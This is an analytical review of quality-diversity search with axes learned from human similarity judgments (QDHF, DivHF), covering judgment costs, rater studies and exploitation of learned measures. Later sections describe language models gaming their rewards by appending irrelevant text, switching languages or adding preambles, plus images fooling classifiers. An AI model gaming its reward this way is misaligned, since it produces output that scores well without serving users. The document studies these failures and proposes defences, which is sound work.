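Ding and colleagues varied the number of judgments in the arm task and tested each learned projection on judgments not used to train it. The QD score rose with the projection's accuracy on this test. They concluded that QDHF users can track this accuracy to estimate whether they have collected enough judgments. This would be useful because measuring accuracy requires only some extra judgments, whereas computing the true QD score requires the judge's descriptor.

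DivHF's results on HalfCheetah show that this claim does not always hold. The simple network with QDHF's type of loss predicted the judge's full order 34.7% of the time, and the search that used it reached a QD score of 1,368,209. DivHF predicted the order 56.3% of the time, but its search scored 852,532. Among the four versions that used judgments, the two least accurate had the highest scores and the most accurate had the lowest.

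The other three robots behaved more as Ding and colleagues would expect. On each of them, ranking the four versions by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by QD score, except that one adjacent pair is swapped. Wang and colleagues correctly report that the two orders match when the ranks are averaged over all four robots, but averaging obscures the remaining robot, on which the relationship was almost reversed.

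The two groups' findings are compatible because the groups varied different things. Ding and colleagues gave the same method more answers, which should improve both its predictions and its axes. Wang and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the network and the loss. So a rise in accuracy may be a good sign that more answers are helping one method, but a poor way to choose between methods.

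A more accurate descriptor might produce a worse search for several reasons. Accuracy depends only on the order of the similarities, while the number of solutions that survive also depends on how the descriptor spreads them over the cells. The judge's answers do not fix how far DivHF's descriptors lie from the origin, so one network might spread its outputs over the whole archive while an equally accurate one crowds them into a small part. The test questions were also about recordings collected before the search, so they did not test how well a network ordered the new movements that the search discovered. Finally, a QD score can rise because the solutions are better, even if they are no more varied. Comparing the coverage of the HalfCheetah archives would help separate this last explanation from the others.

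### What the judgments would cost

A simulated judge answered all of these questions, so it was easy to collect many answers. A human judge might plausibly take six seconds per answer for the arm, since a still picture shows everything about it. A gait has to be watched, so if a judge sees three five-second clips one after another and then takes five seconds to decide, each answer takes 20 seconds.

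| Experiment | Judgments | At 6 seconds each | At 20 seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QDHF, maze | 200 | 20 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| QDHF, arm | 1,000 | 1.7 hours | 5.6 hours |
| DivHF, walking robots | 25,000 | 42 hours | 139 hours |

For comparison, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short clips, and needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time for most tasks. QDHF's budgets are in or near that range, while DivHF's would take one person roughly one to three and a half working weeks. Wang and colleagues also tried 10,000 and 50,000 questions, and report that asking too few can lead to poor performance.

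Money is less of an obstacle than time. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, estimated one cent for each triplet answer from a crowd worker, plus fees and questions to catch careless workers. With those extras, 25,000 answers would cost about $350. They also collected triplets more cheaply by showing workers one picture of food beside a grid of 16 others and asking for the four that would taste most like it. Each of the four chosen pictures is then counted as closer to the first than each of the 12 others, so one screen yields 48 triplets.

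At 48 triplets a screen, 25,000 triplets would need only about 520 screens. They would be less informative than 25,000 separate answers, because all 48 triplets from one screen share the same reference picture. Wilber and colleagues found in simulations that triplets from grids produced a less accurate map than the same number collected singly. The grid was still much better for the same human effort. QDHF could use such a grid without changing its loss. The grid would suit arms and images better than gaits, because 16 robots moving at once are hard to compare.

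### How hard was the test?

In both the arm and the maze, a linear projection of QDHF's features could match the judge's descriptor exactly. Learning the right combination of features from the judgments was still a real task, but the features already contained all the information needed.

The difficult part, summing the joint angles and taking the sines and cosines of the sums, was already done when the arm's features were prepared. No linear projection of the raw angles could have worked, because turning the first joint through a full circle leaves the tip where it was but changes the arm's position on any axis that gives that joint's angle some weight. AURORA received the same features, so they do not bias its comparison with QDHF. But the scores do not measure how QDHF would perform if the features captured only part of what the judge cared about, as CLIP's features may do for images.

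DivHF faced a harder test because its network had to work out how long each foot spent on the ground from a recording of the whole movement, and no one had reduced the problem to a weighted sum. This may be one reason it fell further short of the true axes. The two sets of results could differ more because of how the features were prepared than because of the losses or the questions.

The simulated judges were also much easier to learn from than people. Each one used a fixed distance measure, so its answers did not depend on the wording or on the other solutions in view. It attended to exactly as many differences as the learned space had axes, and no second judge disagreed with it. A researcher could write any of the descriptors in a line of code. Bendib and colleagues still use one of them, the foot-contact pattern of a walking robot, as their example of a descriptor. Experimenters need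 known descriptors like these to check the result, but nobody would need to ask for judgments when the descriptor is so easy to write.

These experiments therefore test whether a method can recover a known descriptor, but not whether people would find the resulting variety meaningful. Even a search that recovered the judge's axes perfectly would miss differences the judge ignores. If the judge measures tip positions, for example, the search would still discard arm A from the three-joint example, although A can reach over an obstacle and D cannot.

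## Do people see and want the diversity that results?

Nobody can specify the true descriptor of a picture, so Ding and colleagues asked people to judge QDHF's images. Their study is the main evidence on whether people notice and like the variety that learned axes produce.

### Searching through an image generator's starting noise

Stable Diffusion, the image generator in this experiment, turns a block of random numbers (the noise) step by step into a picture that fits a text prompt. Changing the noise changes the picture, even with the same prompt. Ding and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and searched over the noise, so each solution is a list of 16,384 numbers (4 × 64 × 64). MAP-Elites adds a small random amount to each number in a list, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 turns the result into a new picture. The search doesn't need access to the generator's internals.

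CLIP supplies both the quality score and the features that QDHF projects onto two axes. DreamSim, used in place of human judges, provides the 10,000 similarity judgments in four batches of 2,500 during the 200 iterations.

The alternative was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates 2,000 pictures from random noise and keeps the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. Ding and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 prompts with a single concept, such as "an image of a cat on the sofa", and 100 with two objects, such as "a red apple and a yellow banana".

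### Where DreamSim's judgments come from

To train DreamSim, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected a dataset of human similarity judgments called NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity). They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set from a single prompt, "An image of a" followed by a category such as a type of flower or food. Online workers saw one picture as the reference and said which of the other two was more like it, the same question people answer in QDHF. Over ten rounds of voting, Fu and colleagues dropped any set on which two people disagreed. They kept 20,019 sets, with an average of seven unanimous votes each.

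DreamSim consists of existing image networks adjusted with a triplet loss like QDHF's. The full version, which combines three networks, chose the same picture as people in 96.2 per cent of the sets held back for testing, up from 90.8 per cent before the adjustment. QDHF used a smaller version built on only one of the three, DINO.

DreamSim was a sensible choice for this experiment because it had been trained on Stable Diffusion pictures, and many of QDHF's single-concept prompts have the same form as those used to generate NIGHTS. But its accuracy was measured only on questions that people answered unanimously, and Fu and colleagues had removed four fifths of the original sets. Many of the removed sets may have been only slightly ambiguous. If 80 per cent of people would choose the same picture, the chance that seven voters all agree is only 21 per cent. QDHF applies DreamSim to whatever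 pictures the search produces, including close calls on which nobody has measured its accuracy.

Fu and colleagues also deliberately sought quick, instinctive judgments. They concluded that snap judgments depend more on appearance than on category, because training on NIGHTS made the networks worse at predicting people's answers about objects from different categories. QDHF's axes for images therefore represent differences that people see at a glance. Someone choosing an illustration for a book might care more about mood or what is happening in the scene.

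### What the raters chose

Ding and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 50 evaluations for each prompt. For a single-concept prompt, a rater saw 16 pictures from each method, without knowing which method had made them, and chose the more diverse set and the set they preferred. For a two-object prompt, each set had nine pictures, and the rater chose the set that matched the prompt more accurately. Raters could also answer that they couldn't decide.

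| Measure | Best-of-n | QDHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP score, one concept | 67.64 | 68.47 |
| Mean distance between pictures, one concept | 0.405 | 0.517 |
| Raters found the set more diverse, one concept | 24.8% | 66.7% |
| Raters preferred the set, one concept | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| CLIP score, two objects | 71.58 | 71.77 |
| Mean distance between pictures, two objects | 0.410 | 0.543 |
| Raters found the set more accurate, two objects | 40.6% | 52.8% |

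Diversity here is the average distance between all pairs of pictures in a set, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the pictures' DreamSim features. On single-concept prompts, it was 28 per cent higher for QDHF than for best-of-n. QDHF also had slightly higher CLIP scores, even though best-of-n selects its pictures by CLIP score alone. By this measure, the extra variety did not lower quality.

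The two-object prompts show that diversity can be useful whether or not people like it. Image generators of this kind often mix up the attributes of two objects. When asked for a brown car and a red clock, Stable Diffusion tended to make the car red too. CLIP often gives such pictures a high score despite the mistake. If each picture has a 20 per cent chance of being right, nine independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of including a correct one, whereas nine near-copies have little more than a 20 per cent chance. QDHF's lead on accuracy was smaller than its lead on perceived diversity, but it suggests that the pictures also varied in how they combined the objects.

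The raters earned one cent per evaluation. To earn 10 dollars an hour, a rater would have had to compare 32 pictures and answer both questions in 3.6 seconds. If hurried raters answered at random, they would have pulled the two percentages together, so QDHF's true lead could be larger. In an earlier study by Ding and colleagues, 46 people filled in an online form about six prompts. They judged QDHF's set more diverse in 75.7 per cent of their answers and best-of-n's in 8.7 per cent. The two studies used different numbers of prompts and different raters, so pay may not explain why their results differ.

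### Noticing diversity and wanting it

Ding and colleagues published the votes for each prompt in the earlier study. The table gives the QDHF votes first and the best-of-n votes second. The remaining participants found it hard to decide.

| Prompt | More diverse | Preferred | Mean distance, QDHF | Mean distance, best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astronaut riding a horse on Mars | 43 to 2 | 19 to 22 | 0.565 | 0.422 |
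| Bear in a national park | 36 to 2 | 24 to 12 | 0.434 | 0.293 |
| Cat on the sofa | 38 to 3 | 30 to 8 | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Person playing guitar | 36 to 8 | 29 to 14 | 0.571 | 0.437 |
| Dog in the park | 25 to 5 | 30 to 7 | 0.603 | 0.564 |
| Urban downtown | 31 to 4 | 20 to 10 | 0.448 | 0.388 |

For the astronaut prompt, nearly everyone saw more diversity in QDHF's set, but slightly more people preferred the less diverse one. Ding and colleagues write that more than half preferred it, but in these counts it was 22 of 46. The lead of three votes could easily be chance. Based on participants' comments, they suggest that people sometimes want pictures that are less diverse but more focused on the content. QDHF's average CLIP score was also slightly lower for this prompt, at 71.85 against 72.15.

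The dog prompt shows the reverse pattern. It had the fewest votes for QDHF's set as the more diverse one, but no prompt had more people who preferred QDHF's set. Across the six prompts, preference did not rise with perceived diversity, so people may have preferred QDHF's pictures for other reasons. How well the pictures matched the prompt doesn't explain the preferences either, since QDHF's CLIP score improved most for urban downtown, where only 20 people preferred its set.

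Ding and colleagues conclude from the later study that most users prefer to have such diversity, but the totals don't establish this. Raters judged QDHF's set more diverse in 66.7 per cent of evaluations and preferred it in 58.4 per cent. They must therefore have done both in at least 25.1 per cent, but the totals don't show how much more often they did. Asking raters why they preferred a set, or comparing sets with equally good pictures, would give a clearer answer.

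QDHF's images of an urban downtown included both day and night scenes, but Ding and colleagues saw little other variety. They think the most likely reason is that DreamSim generalises poorly to cityscapes. This fits a finding by Fu and colleagues that DreamSim is more sensitive to foreground objects than to background such as sky and road, which fill much of a street view. If DreamSim does not detect a difference, the projection cannot learn to preserve it from DreamSim's judgments.

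Ding and colleagues first gave the same explanation for the dog, suggesting that DreamSim might miss differences between breeds. Another possibility is that the search had less variety left to add, because best-of-n's dogs were already 0.564 apart on average, almost the same as QDHF's astronauts.

### How much did human judgments contribute?

Because DreamSim both supplied the judgments that trained the axes and measured the distances between the resulting pictures, only the human study provides an independent check. A higher distance shows that the search spread its pictures out by DreamSim's measure, and any difference that DreamSim detects in error would count as a success.

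On that check, DreamSim's measure of a whole set seems to have followed what people saw, though the study covered only six prompts. The increase in mean distance had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of people who found QDHF's set more diverse. The dog and urban downtown prompts had the two smallest increases and the fewest votes for QDHF.

A set of pictures can have a high mean distance and still contain a lot of repetition. If a set had 200 copies of one picture and 200 of another, and the two pictures were a distance of 1 apart, the mean distance would be 0.50, close to QDHF's 0.517. The standard deviation would also be 0.50, whereas QDHF's was 0.153, which rules out anything so extreme. A higher standard deviation only means that some pairs are much further apart than others, though Ding and colleagues treat it as a further sign of diversity.

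The human study has a different limitation: its baseline, best-of-n, is not designed to produce diverse pictures. The choice of pictures shown to raters widened the gap further. For best-of-n, they saw the 16 pictures with the highest CLIP scores out of 2,000 generated, while for QDHF they saw an evenly spaced sample of its archive. A stronger baseline would pick 16 pictures from the same 2,000 that were as different from each other as possible while still matching the prompt. If raters found that set as diverse as QDHF's, there would be little need for the search.

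Ding and colleagues tried a version of best-of-n meant to make the starting noise more varied. Before generating each picture, it draws 100 random blocks of noise and uses the one furthest from the previous block. This hardly changes the noise, because random blocks of 16,384 numbers are all almost equally far apart, and the furthest of 100 is only about 1 per cent further away than average. Mean distance rose only from 0.405 to 0.412. Ding and colleagues concluded that Stable Diffusion has a strong built-in bias that makes diverse pictures hard to find, but this method is a weak test of the generator.

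The noise may also have put best-of-n at a disadvantage. Stable Diffusion normally starts from noise drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but Ding and colleagues report drawing best-of-n's noise uniformly between 0 and 1. Two blocks of noise drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with about 0 for two ordinary blocks. If their code matches this description, best-of-n's pictures started from unusually similar noise and may have been less varied than normal Stable Diffusion output. QDHF repeatedly makes random changes to its noise, which could move it outside that range and might have added variety whatever axes it used.

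The number of pictures is unclear too. Ding and colleagues state that QDHF and best-of-n each generated 2,000, but 200 iterations of five pictures make 1,000. QDHF may have generated extra pictures at the start, because the first batch had 2,500 triplet questions and five pictures allow only 30 different ones. If QDHF generated only 1,000, best-of-n had twice as many pictures to choose from, which would make QDHF's higher CLIP score more impressive. But best-of-n would then have kept the top fifth of its pictures, rather than the top two fifths it would have kept from 1,000. This stricter selection could have made its set less diverse.

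The most important missing comparison is a search whose axes are not learned from human judgments. Ding and colleagues ran AURORA on the arm and the maze but not on images. They could have found two axes by principal component analysis of the CLIP features, or chosen two at random. Any such axes would make MAP-Elites keep pictures whose CLIP features differ, and many of those pictures would look different to people. Random axes might therefore account for much of the increase from 0.405 to 0.517, or very little. The earlier tasks don't show which is more likely, since human judgments helped a lot on the arm but hardly at all in the maze.

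The image experiment supports the claim that QDHF as a whole produces sets of images that people find more diverse than those from best-of-n. It cannot show how much of the difference comes from the human judgments and how much from MAP-Elites, the CLIP features or the choice of which pictures to display.

### Do neighbouring cells look alike?

Raters compared whole sets and may have had different ideas of "more diverse", since nobody told them which differences to look for. Nobody asked them whether neighbouring cells held similar pictures or whether they could see a trend along either axis, and a set can look diverse even if its arrangement makes no sense to the person browsing it. Ding and colleagues, not the raters, described the trends in the bear pictures.

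Researchers have run this kind of test on other learned spaces. *Learning Interaction between Image and Layout Priors for Joint Image-Layout Generation* (2026) introduces a learned space for design templates and tests it with 104 people, 58 of them design experts. Each participant saw a template, its nearest neighbour in the learned space and a random template, and said which of the other two was more like the first. Across 30 such questions, participants chose the nearest neighbour 83.4 per cent of the time.

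A random template is often easy to reject, so QDHF would need a harder version of the test. Raters could see a picture from one cell, a picture from the next cell and a picture from three cells away. If they judged the next cell's picture more similar to the first only about half the time, the archive's fine divisions would mean little to them, even if its opposite corners looked very different. The triplets would need careful selection. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), which collects human votes on both overall similarity and named aspects of it, warns that randomly chosen triplets often contain one picture that differs from the others in every respect, and such triplets cannot show which differences a model has learned.

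A test of the axes themselves could follow *T-DIG* (2026), which studied image generators that let users request a particular kind of variety. Raters saw the prompt and the requested axis, then scored each set of images from 1 to 10 on how much it varied along that axis and how well it matched the prompt. For QDHF's bears, raters could score how much the bear's size changes from left to right. Scoring variety and prompt match separately also helps to distinguish diversity from quality. *ELROND* (2026) also asks separately about usefulness, diversity and creativity, and tells participants to ignore style and background. That instruction would matter for QDHF because much of the variety in its bear pictures is in the scenery.

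No quality-diversity study of images or designs from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared learned axes with human ratings. Recent work mostly uses axes chosen by hand. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, searched for pictures of Tom Cruise that varied in age and hair length, which they measured by comparing CLIP's features for each picture with those for a text description. They also introduced a task in which 1,024 coloured circles must reproduce a target image. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses the same task and defines its axes with formulas for properties such as the circles' average size and the harmony of their colours. These descriptors make search algorithms easy to compare, but comparing algorithms does not test whether people see the differences that the formulas measure.

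*Evolve to Inspire* (2025) describes an attempt to use a vision-language model to place images on two named axes, such as detail and style. The model's ratings were too coarse and inconsistent to guide MAP-Elites, and users had the extra burden of choosing suitable axes. In related work, Albuquerque and colleagues found that most earlier studies of automatic image-diversity measures did not validate them with human evaluation. Ding and colleagues did include human evaluation, and a test of neighbouring cells could reuse their existing archives.

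## Can the search exploit a learned sense of difference?

MAP-Elites selects which solutions to keep using only the learned descriptor and the quality score, so nothing in the algorithm prevents the search from exploiting errors in the descriptor.

### Four ways to fill a cell without adding meaningful variety

A picture's descriptor can change even when people can't see any difference. QDHF places a picture on each axis by adding up 512 weighted CLIP features. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.05, and an invisible change to the picture shifts each feature by 0.002. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel and the picture moves about 0.002 along the axis. If they all move the picture in the same direction, it moves 0.051. With 20 cells along an axis of length 1, that is more than the width of a cell, so two indistinguishable pictures end up in different cells.

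People may also notice differences they don't care about. Suppose three robots walk in the same way but swing their arms through 10, 12 and 20 degrees. A judge asked whether the first is more like the second or the third will choose the second, even if the judge doesn't care about arm swing. With a margin of 0.05, the triplet loss for this answer reaches zero only if the projection gives arm swing a weight of at least 0.00625 per degree, because the first robot differs from the third by 8 degrees more than it differs from the second. At that weight, swings from 0 to 90 degrees would spread over 0.56 units, or 28 of the 50 columns on an axis of length 1. Answers about other robots may reduce the weight, but a judge answering QDHF's question cannot report that a difference is unimportant.

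A poor solution can enter an empty cell because the cell holds no better one. Suppose the search has filled 300 of an image archive's 400 cells with pictures whose quality scores average 0.70. The QD score, which is the sum of the quality scores, is 210. If the search fills the other 100 cells with pictures that barely match the prompt and score 0.30, the QD score rises to 240 and coverage rises from 75 to 100 per cent, but average quality falls to 0.60.

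The search may also find solutions unlike any that people judged, and a linear projection still gives them positions on the axis. In the earlier gait example, the learned axis had a weight of 5 per metre of foot height, and the judge compared gaits that lifted the feet between 0.05 and 0.20 metres, a range of 0.75 units on the axis. If the search discovers somersaults that lift the feet between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, they cover a full unit. The archive then gives somersaults more room than all the shuffling and prancing gaits together, although nobody has judged somersaults to differ that much from one another. If the designer stretches a 50-cell grid to run from 0 to 5.5, the ordinary gaits share about seven cells.

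### How rare errors can fill an archive

In MAP-Elites, solutions with a wrong descriptor are more likely to survive because they often land in empty cells, even though the search doesn't look for descriptor errors. Suppose a search tries 100,000 solutions, and those with correct descriptors can reach only 500 of the 2,500 cells. If 1 per cent of solutions get a wrong descriptor that puts them in a random cell, the other 99,000 compete for 500 cells. The 1,000 misplaced solutions would fill about 660 of the remaining 2,000 cells, making up 57 per cent of the archive.

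Errors would do less damage if they clustered in a few cells. But misplaced solutions also become parents, and their offspring may inherit the traits that caused the descriptor's error. This false variety raises coverage and usually the QD score, so users can't detect it from either number.

### Images that fool a classifier

MAP-Elites exploited a learned classifier in one of its earliest uses. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used MAP-Elites to search for images that a neural network would recognise. The archive had one cell for each of the network's categories, such as starfish or baseball. The quality score was the network's confidence that an image belonged to the category, and a new image replaced the current one in any category where it scored higher.

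They tried two ways of building an image: setting every pixel separately, and using a small network to calculate each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. They tested both on a network trained to read handwritten digits and on one trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Categories | How the search built images | Generations | Median confidence |
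| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognise the images. The highest-scoring image for starfish had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for baseball had red stitching on a white background, but neither showed the object. The search had found features that distinguish a category from the others, and these were enough for a high score from the network, even without the rest of the object. The problem was mostly with the network, since visitors to the website Picbreeder had used the same pattern-building method to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked.

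These results show that MAP-Elites can exploit a learned judge without access to its internal workings, and that the space of possible solutions affects how easily it does so. They do not transfer directly to QDHF, because the network supplied fixed categories and a quality score, and the experiments used no similarity judgments. QDHF's image search also works through Stable Diffusion, which tends to produce photograph-like images and would have trouble producing most of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found. The generator therefore gives QDHF some protection that a search over raw pixels would lack.

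Nguyen and colleagues note that the same images were nonetheless surprisingly diverse, because the search had to find different features for different categories. Their 2015 paper *Innovation Engines* presented the combination of MAP-Elites and a classifier as a way to generate interesting novelty automatically. A juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming accepted a selection of the images and gave it an award. Whether a search has gamed its measure therefore depends on what the user wanted the measure for. This archive would have been useless to someone who wanted pictures of starfish, but it might have pleased someone who wanted striking patterns.

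### How easily can a similarity model be fooled?

Later work has tested networks that measure how similar two pictures are. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines cases where the models' rankings match people's judgments of which of two pictures is closer to a reference. Changes too small for people to see often reversed the models' rankings. *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out that similarity measures built on neural networks inherit the networks' sensitivity to such changes, and proposes training LPIPS, a widely used measure, on deliberately altered pictures to make it more robust.

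DreamSim has the same weakness. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered pictures from NIGHTS, the dataset of human judgments used to train DreamSim. The altered copies looked identical to the originals, but DreamSim placed some of them as far from the originals as it places pictures of completely different things. Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked DINO and CLIP, which QDHF used for its stand-in judge and its features.

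Their attack used the network's calculations to work out how to change each pixel. MAP-Elites makes random changes and uses only their results, and QDHF's image search tried at most a few thousand pictures. The attack proves that large errors exist near ordinary pictures, but not that QDHF would find them.

Ghazanfari and colleagues built a replacement, LipSim, that limits how far such errors can go. Its features cannot move further than the picture itself moves, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. This gives a guarantee for triplet questions. If LipSim puts reference x closer to x₁ than to x₀, its answer stays the same as long as the change to x is smaller than

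(d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

where d is LipSim's distance and f gives a picture's features. If the two distances are 0.5 and 0.3 and the features of x₀ and x₁ are 0.8 apart, the limit is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

LipSim's guarantee covers only small changes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Raising each by one level out of 255 would be invisible, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the change has a size of about 1.5, six times the limit. LipSim may well give the right answer beyond its limit, but the guarantee does not cover every change that people fail to see. People would still need to check whether neighbouring pictures in an archive with LipSim's features look different.

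### Correct answers with random text attached

In one documented case, training a language model exploited a learned measure of diversity. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model to give good answers that differed from one another. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the diversity score was the determinant of the matrix of similarities between their embeddings. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.19 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99.

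On school mathematics problems, where the quality reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, the model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then began a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The added text made its answers more diverse by the embedding's measure without putting the correct answer at risk.

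Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the prompt and the answer. The model then added irrelevant text that resembled the prompt. In one answer, it correctly worked out how many hours Bobby spent on lunch and breaks, then invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog. Similarity to the prompt was also measured with embeddings, so the added text about Bobby scored as relevant. The irrelevant text did not appear when a reward model scored the whole response instead of only the final answer.

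In this case reinforcement learning acted on a general-purpose embedding that did not come from human judgments collected for the task, and there was no archive. An archive could have the same weakness, though. If its quality score depended only on the final number, a correct solution could fill one cell with a passage about dogs attached and another with a passage about powers of 5, although people would not want both versions just because they could tell them apart.

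Hand-written measures can fail in the same way. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, measured diversity by how few word sequences or equations a response shared with the others. When they rewarded diversity in every response, the responses became extremely long and accuracy fell. A penalty controlled the length, but accuracy remained poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct responses avoided both problems.

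An archive does protect against gaming by repetition. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to recommend cities, with average pairwise distance as the diversity score. As with sets of pictures, the score was high despite a lot of repetition. In 100 recommendations, the model named New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times. When the determinant was the score instead, it recommended 11 cities. In an archive, identical recommendations would share a cell, so repeating New Orleans would not increase coverage.

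Ding and colleagues do not report any case of QDHF exploiting its learned axes. The failure they report, with city scenes, was a lack of variety, which is a different problem. But their image study would have missed many such exploits because it did not test neighbouring cells. In the arm and maze tasks, the features were the directions of the links and the positions of the robot, which leave little room for invisible changes. DivHF would be a harder test, because its network takes a robot's whole trajectory as input and could respond to many more details.

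### Asking people again

QDHF protects against exploitation mainly by collecting new judgments on solutions from the archive. If the search has discovered somersaults, people can compare them before the next fit. Refitting also removes some false variety when it moves near-copies into the same cell.

The protection ends halfway through the run, when QDHF fits its projection for the last time. In the arm task, the search then tries its last 50,000 arms with the axes fixed, and nobody judges any of them. Even if the axes have become robust for the solutions found so far, they may not be robust for new kinds. Saving one batch of questions for the end would at least show whether the projection still predicts the judge's answers.

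Random questions may also miss the problem. Suppose 1 per cent of the archive consists of near-copies of one solution in different cells, and each of 250 questions uses three solutions drawn at random. About seven questions would include a near-copy. But people need to see two near-copies together to notice that they are alike, and the chance that at least one question would include two is only about 7 per cent. Drawing two solutions from neighbouring cells and a third from further away would make these comparisons much more common.

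Even then, a judge's correct answer may not change the learned axis. Suppose two near-copies are 0.10 apart on the axis, a third solution is 0.20 from the first, and the judge says that the near-copies are more alike. With a margin of 0.05, the triplet loss is already zero, so training leaves the near-copies where they are. If cells are 0.02 wide, they are five cells apart. The loss requires the third solution to be further away, but it never requires two solutions that look the same to be in the same place. Letting judges answer "I can't see a difference" about a pair, and adding the distance between that pair to the loss, would address this directly.

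New judgments can also lead to new exploits. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit network with the fooling images as an extra category. The new network learned to recognise those images, but another search produced new ones that fooled it, and this repeated over many rounds. Similarly, people who judge QDHF's archive can correct the errors they see, but the next stage of the search may find others.

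### Requiring quality before diversity counts

A quality threshold can stop poor solutions from gaining credit for being different. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses one to train language models. Its title refers to a test in which the trained model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, 122 per cent more than before training. For each prompt, a separate reward model scores five responses from the untrained model. A new response gets credit for diversity only if its score is at least

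τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean)

where s_min, s_max and s_mean are the lowest, highest and average of the five scores, and α sets how strict the threshold is. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5.

A version trained for diversity alone had the highest diversity scores, but its accuracy collapsed when it was asked for varied responses. Adding quality and diversity together did not solve this, because a low weight on diversity gave modest gains and a high weight reduced accuracy. The threshold avoids this trade-off because diversity cannot compensate for a quality score below τ.

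The threshold is only as reliable as the model that scores quality. Without a separate penalty for mixing languages, quality still fell in some cases because the model exploited the reward by switching languages. One trained model also began its answers with needless preambles, because the reward model did not penalise wordiness. Removing the preambles raised its quality score on one test from 2.74 to 3.30, but the model had scored 4.14 before training, so the preambles explain less than half of the loss.

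*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to image generators. The model makes a group of pictures for the same prompt. Training increases the reward for a picture that differs from its nearest neighbour, but only if the picture's quality score is above the group's average. The table compares this method with GRPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, after 600 steps of training to write legible text in pictures. The legibility reward did not directly include the table's other measures.

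| Model | Legible text | Aesthetic score | Predicted human preference | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.58 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GARDO without the diversity rule | 0.91 | 5.03 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 5.07 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GRPO improved the text but made everything else worse, while GARDO kept almost all of the improvement with little loss elsewhere. The evidence on diversity is weaker than on quality, because the diversity score measures distances between image features and GARDO's training rewards the same kind of distance. The table therefore can't show whether people would notice the difference in diversity.

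In an archive, a threshold would leave a cell empty until the search found a good enough solution for it. In the example with 400 pictures, a threshold of 0.50 would keep out the 100 that scored 0.30. The threshold could also slow the search, because poor solutions sometimes have good descendants in other cells. To avoid this, a designer could let the search keep all its solutions as parents but show the user only those above the threshold. Neither version would remove a hundred near-copies of one excellent picture, since they would all pass.

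### Keeping some judges for evaluation

A judge that played no part in training can detect gaming that the original judge misses. GARDO uses this idea during training as well as afterwards. It compares a picture's rank on the quality score used for training with its average rank on two other reward models. If a picture beats 95 per cent of its batch on legible text but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two, the gap is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO treats a large gap as a sign of gaming and restrains training on roughly the 10 per cent of pictures with the largest gaps.

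The designer of an archive could do the same with distances. If the learned axes put two pictures far apart and a second similarity model puts them close together, the designer could show the pair to a person. People would then spend their time on the cases most likely to be wrong.

A second model is not fully independent, however, so its agreement with the first is weaker evidence than its disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues found that some of their images fooled both the network used in the search and a second network, even when the second had a different design. Both had learned from the same photographs, so they shared some weaknesses. Other images fooled only the original network.

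People are the better check for invisible changes, because a person only has to report that two pictures look the same. If people took the test of neighbouring cells described earlier, their answers would have to stay out of the training data. A projection fitted to those answers could match them without correctly predicting how people judge other pictures.

### Do learned measures escape the failure of hand-written ones?

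*OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, argues that researchers have repeatedly failed to write down what makes something interesting. A program that seeks novelty can produce endless trivial variations, and one that seeks surprise can get stuck watching random static. These are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OMNI instead uses a language model to pick out tasks that would be interesting for an agent to learn next, on the grounds that the model has learned what people find interesting from a huge amount of text. Zhang and her co-authors Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman later worked on QDHF.

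The argument against hand-written measures is persuasive, but it only partly supports learned ones. A learned measure can include differences that nobody managed to put into words. But after training it is also a fixed formula, and a search can find the places where it departs from human judgment. The classifier and the text embedding were both learned, and optimisation exploited both.

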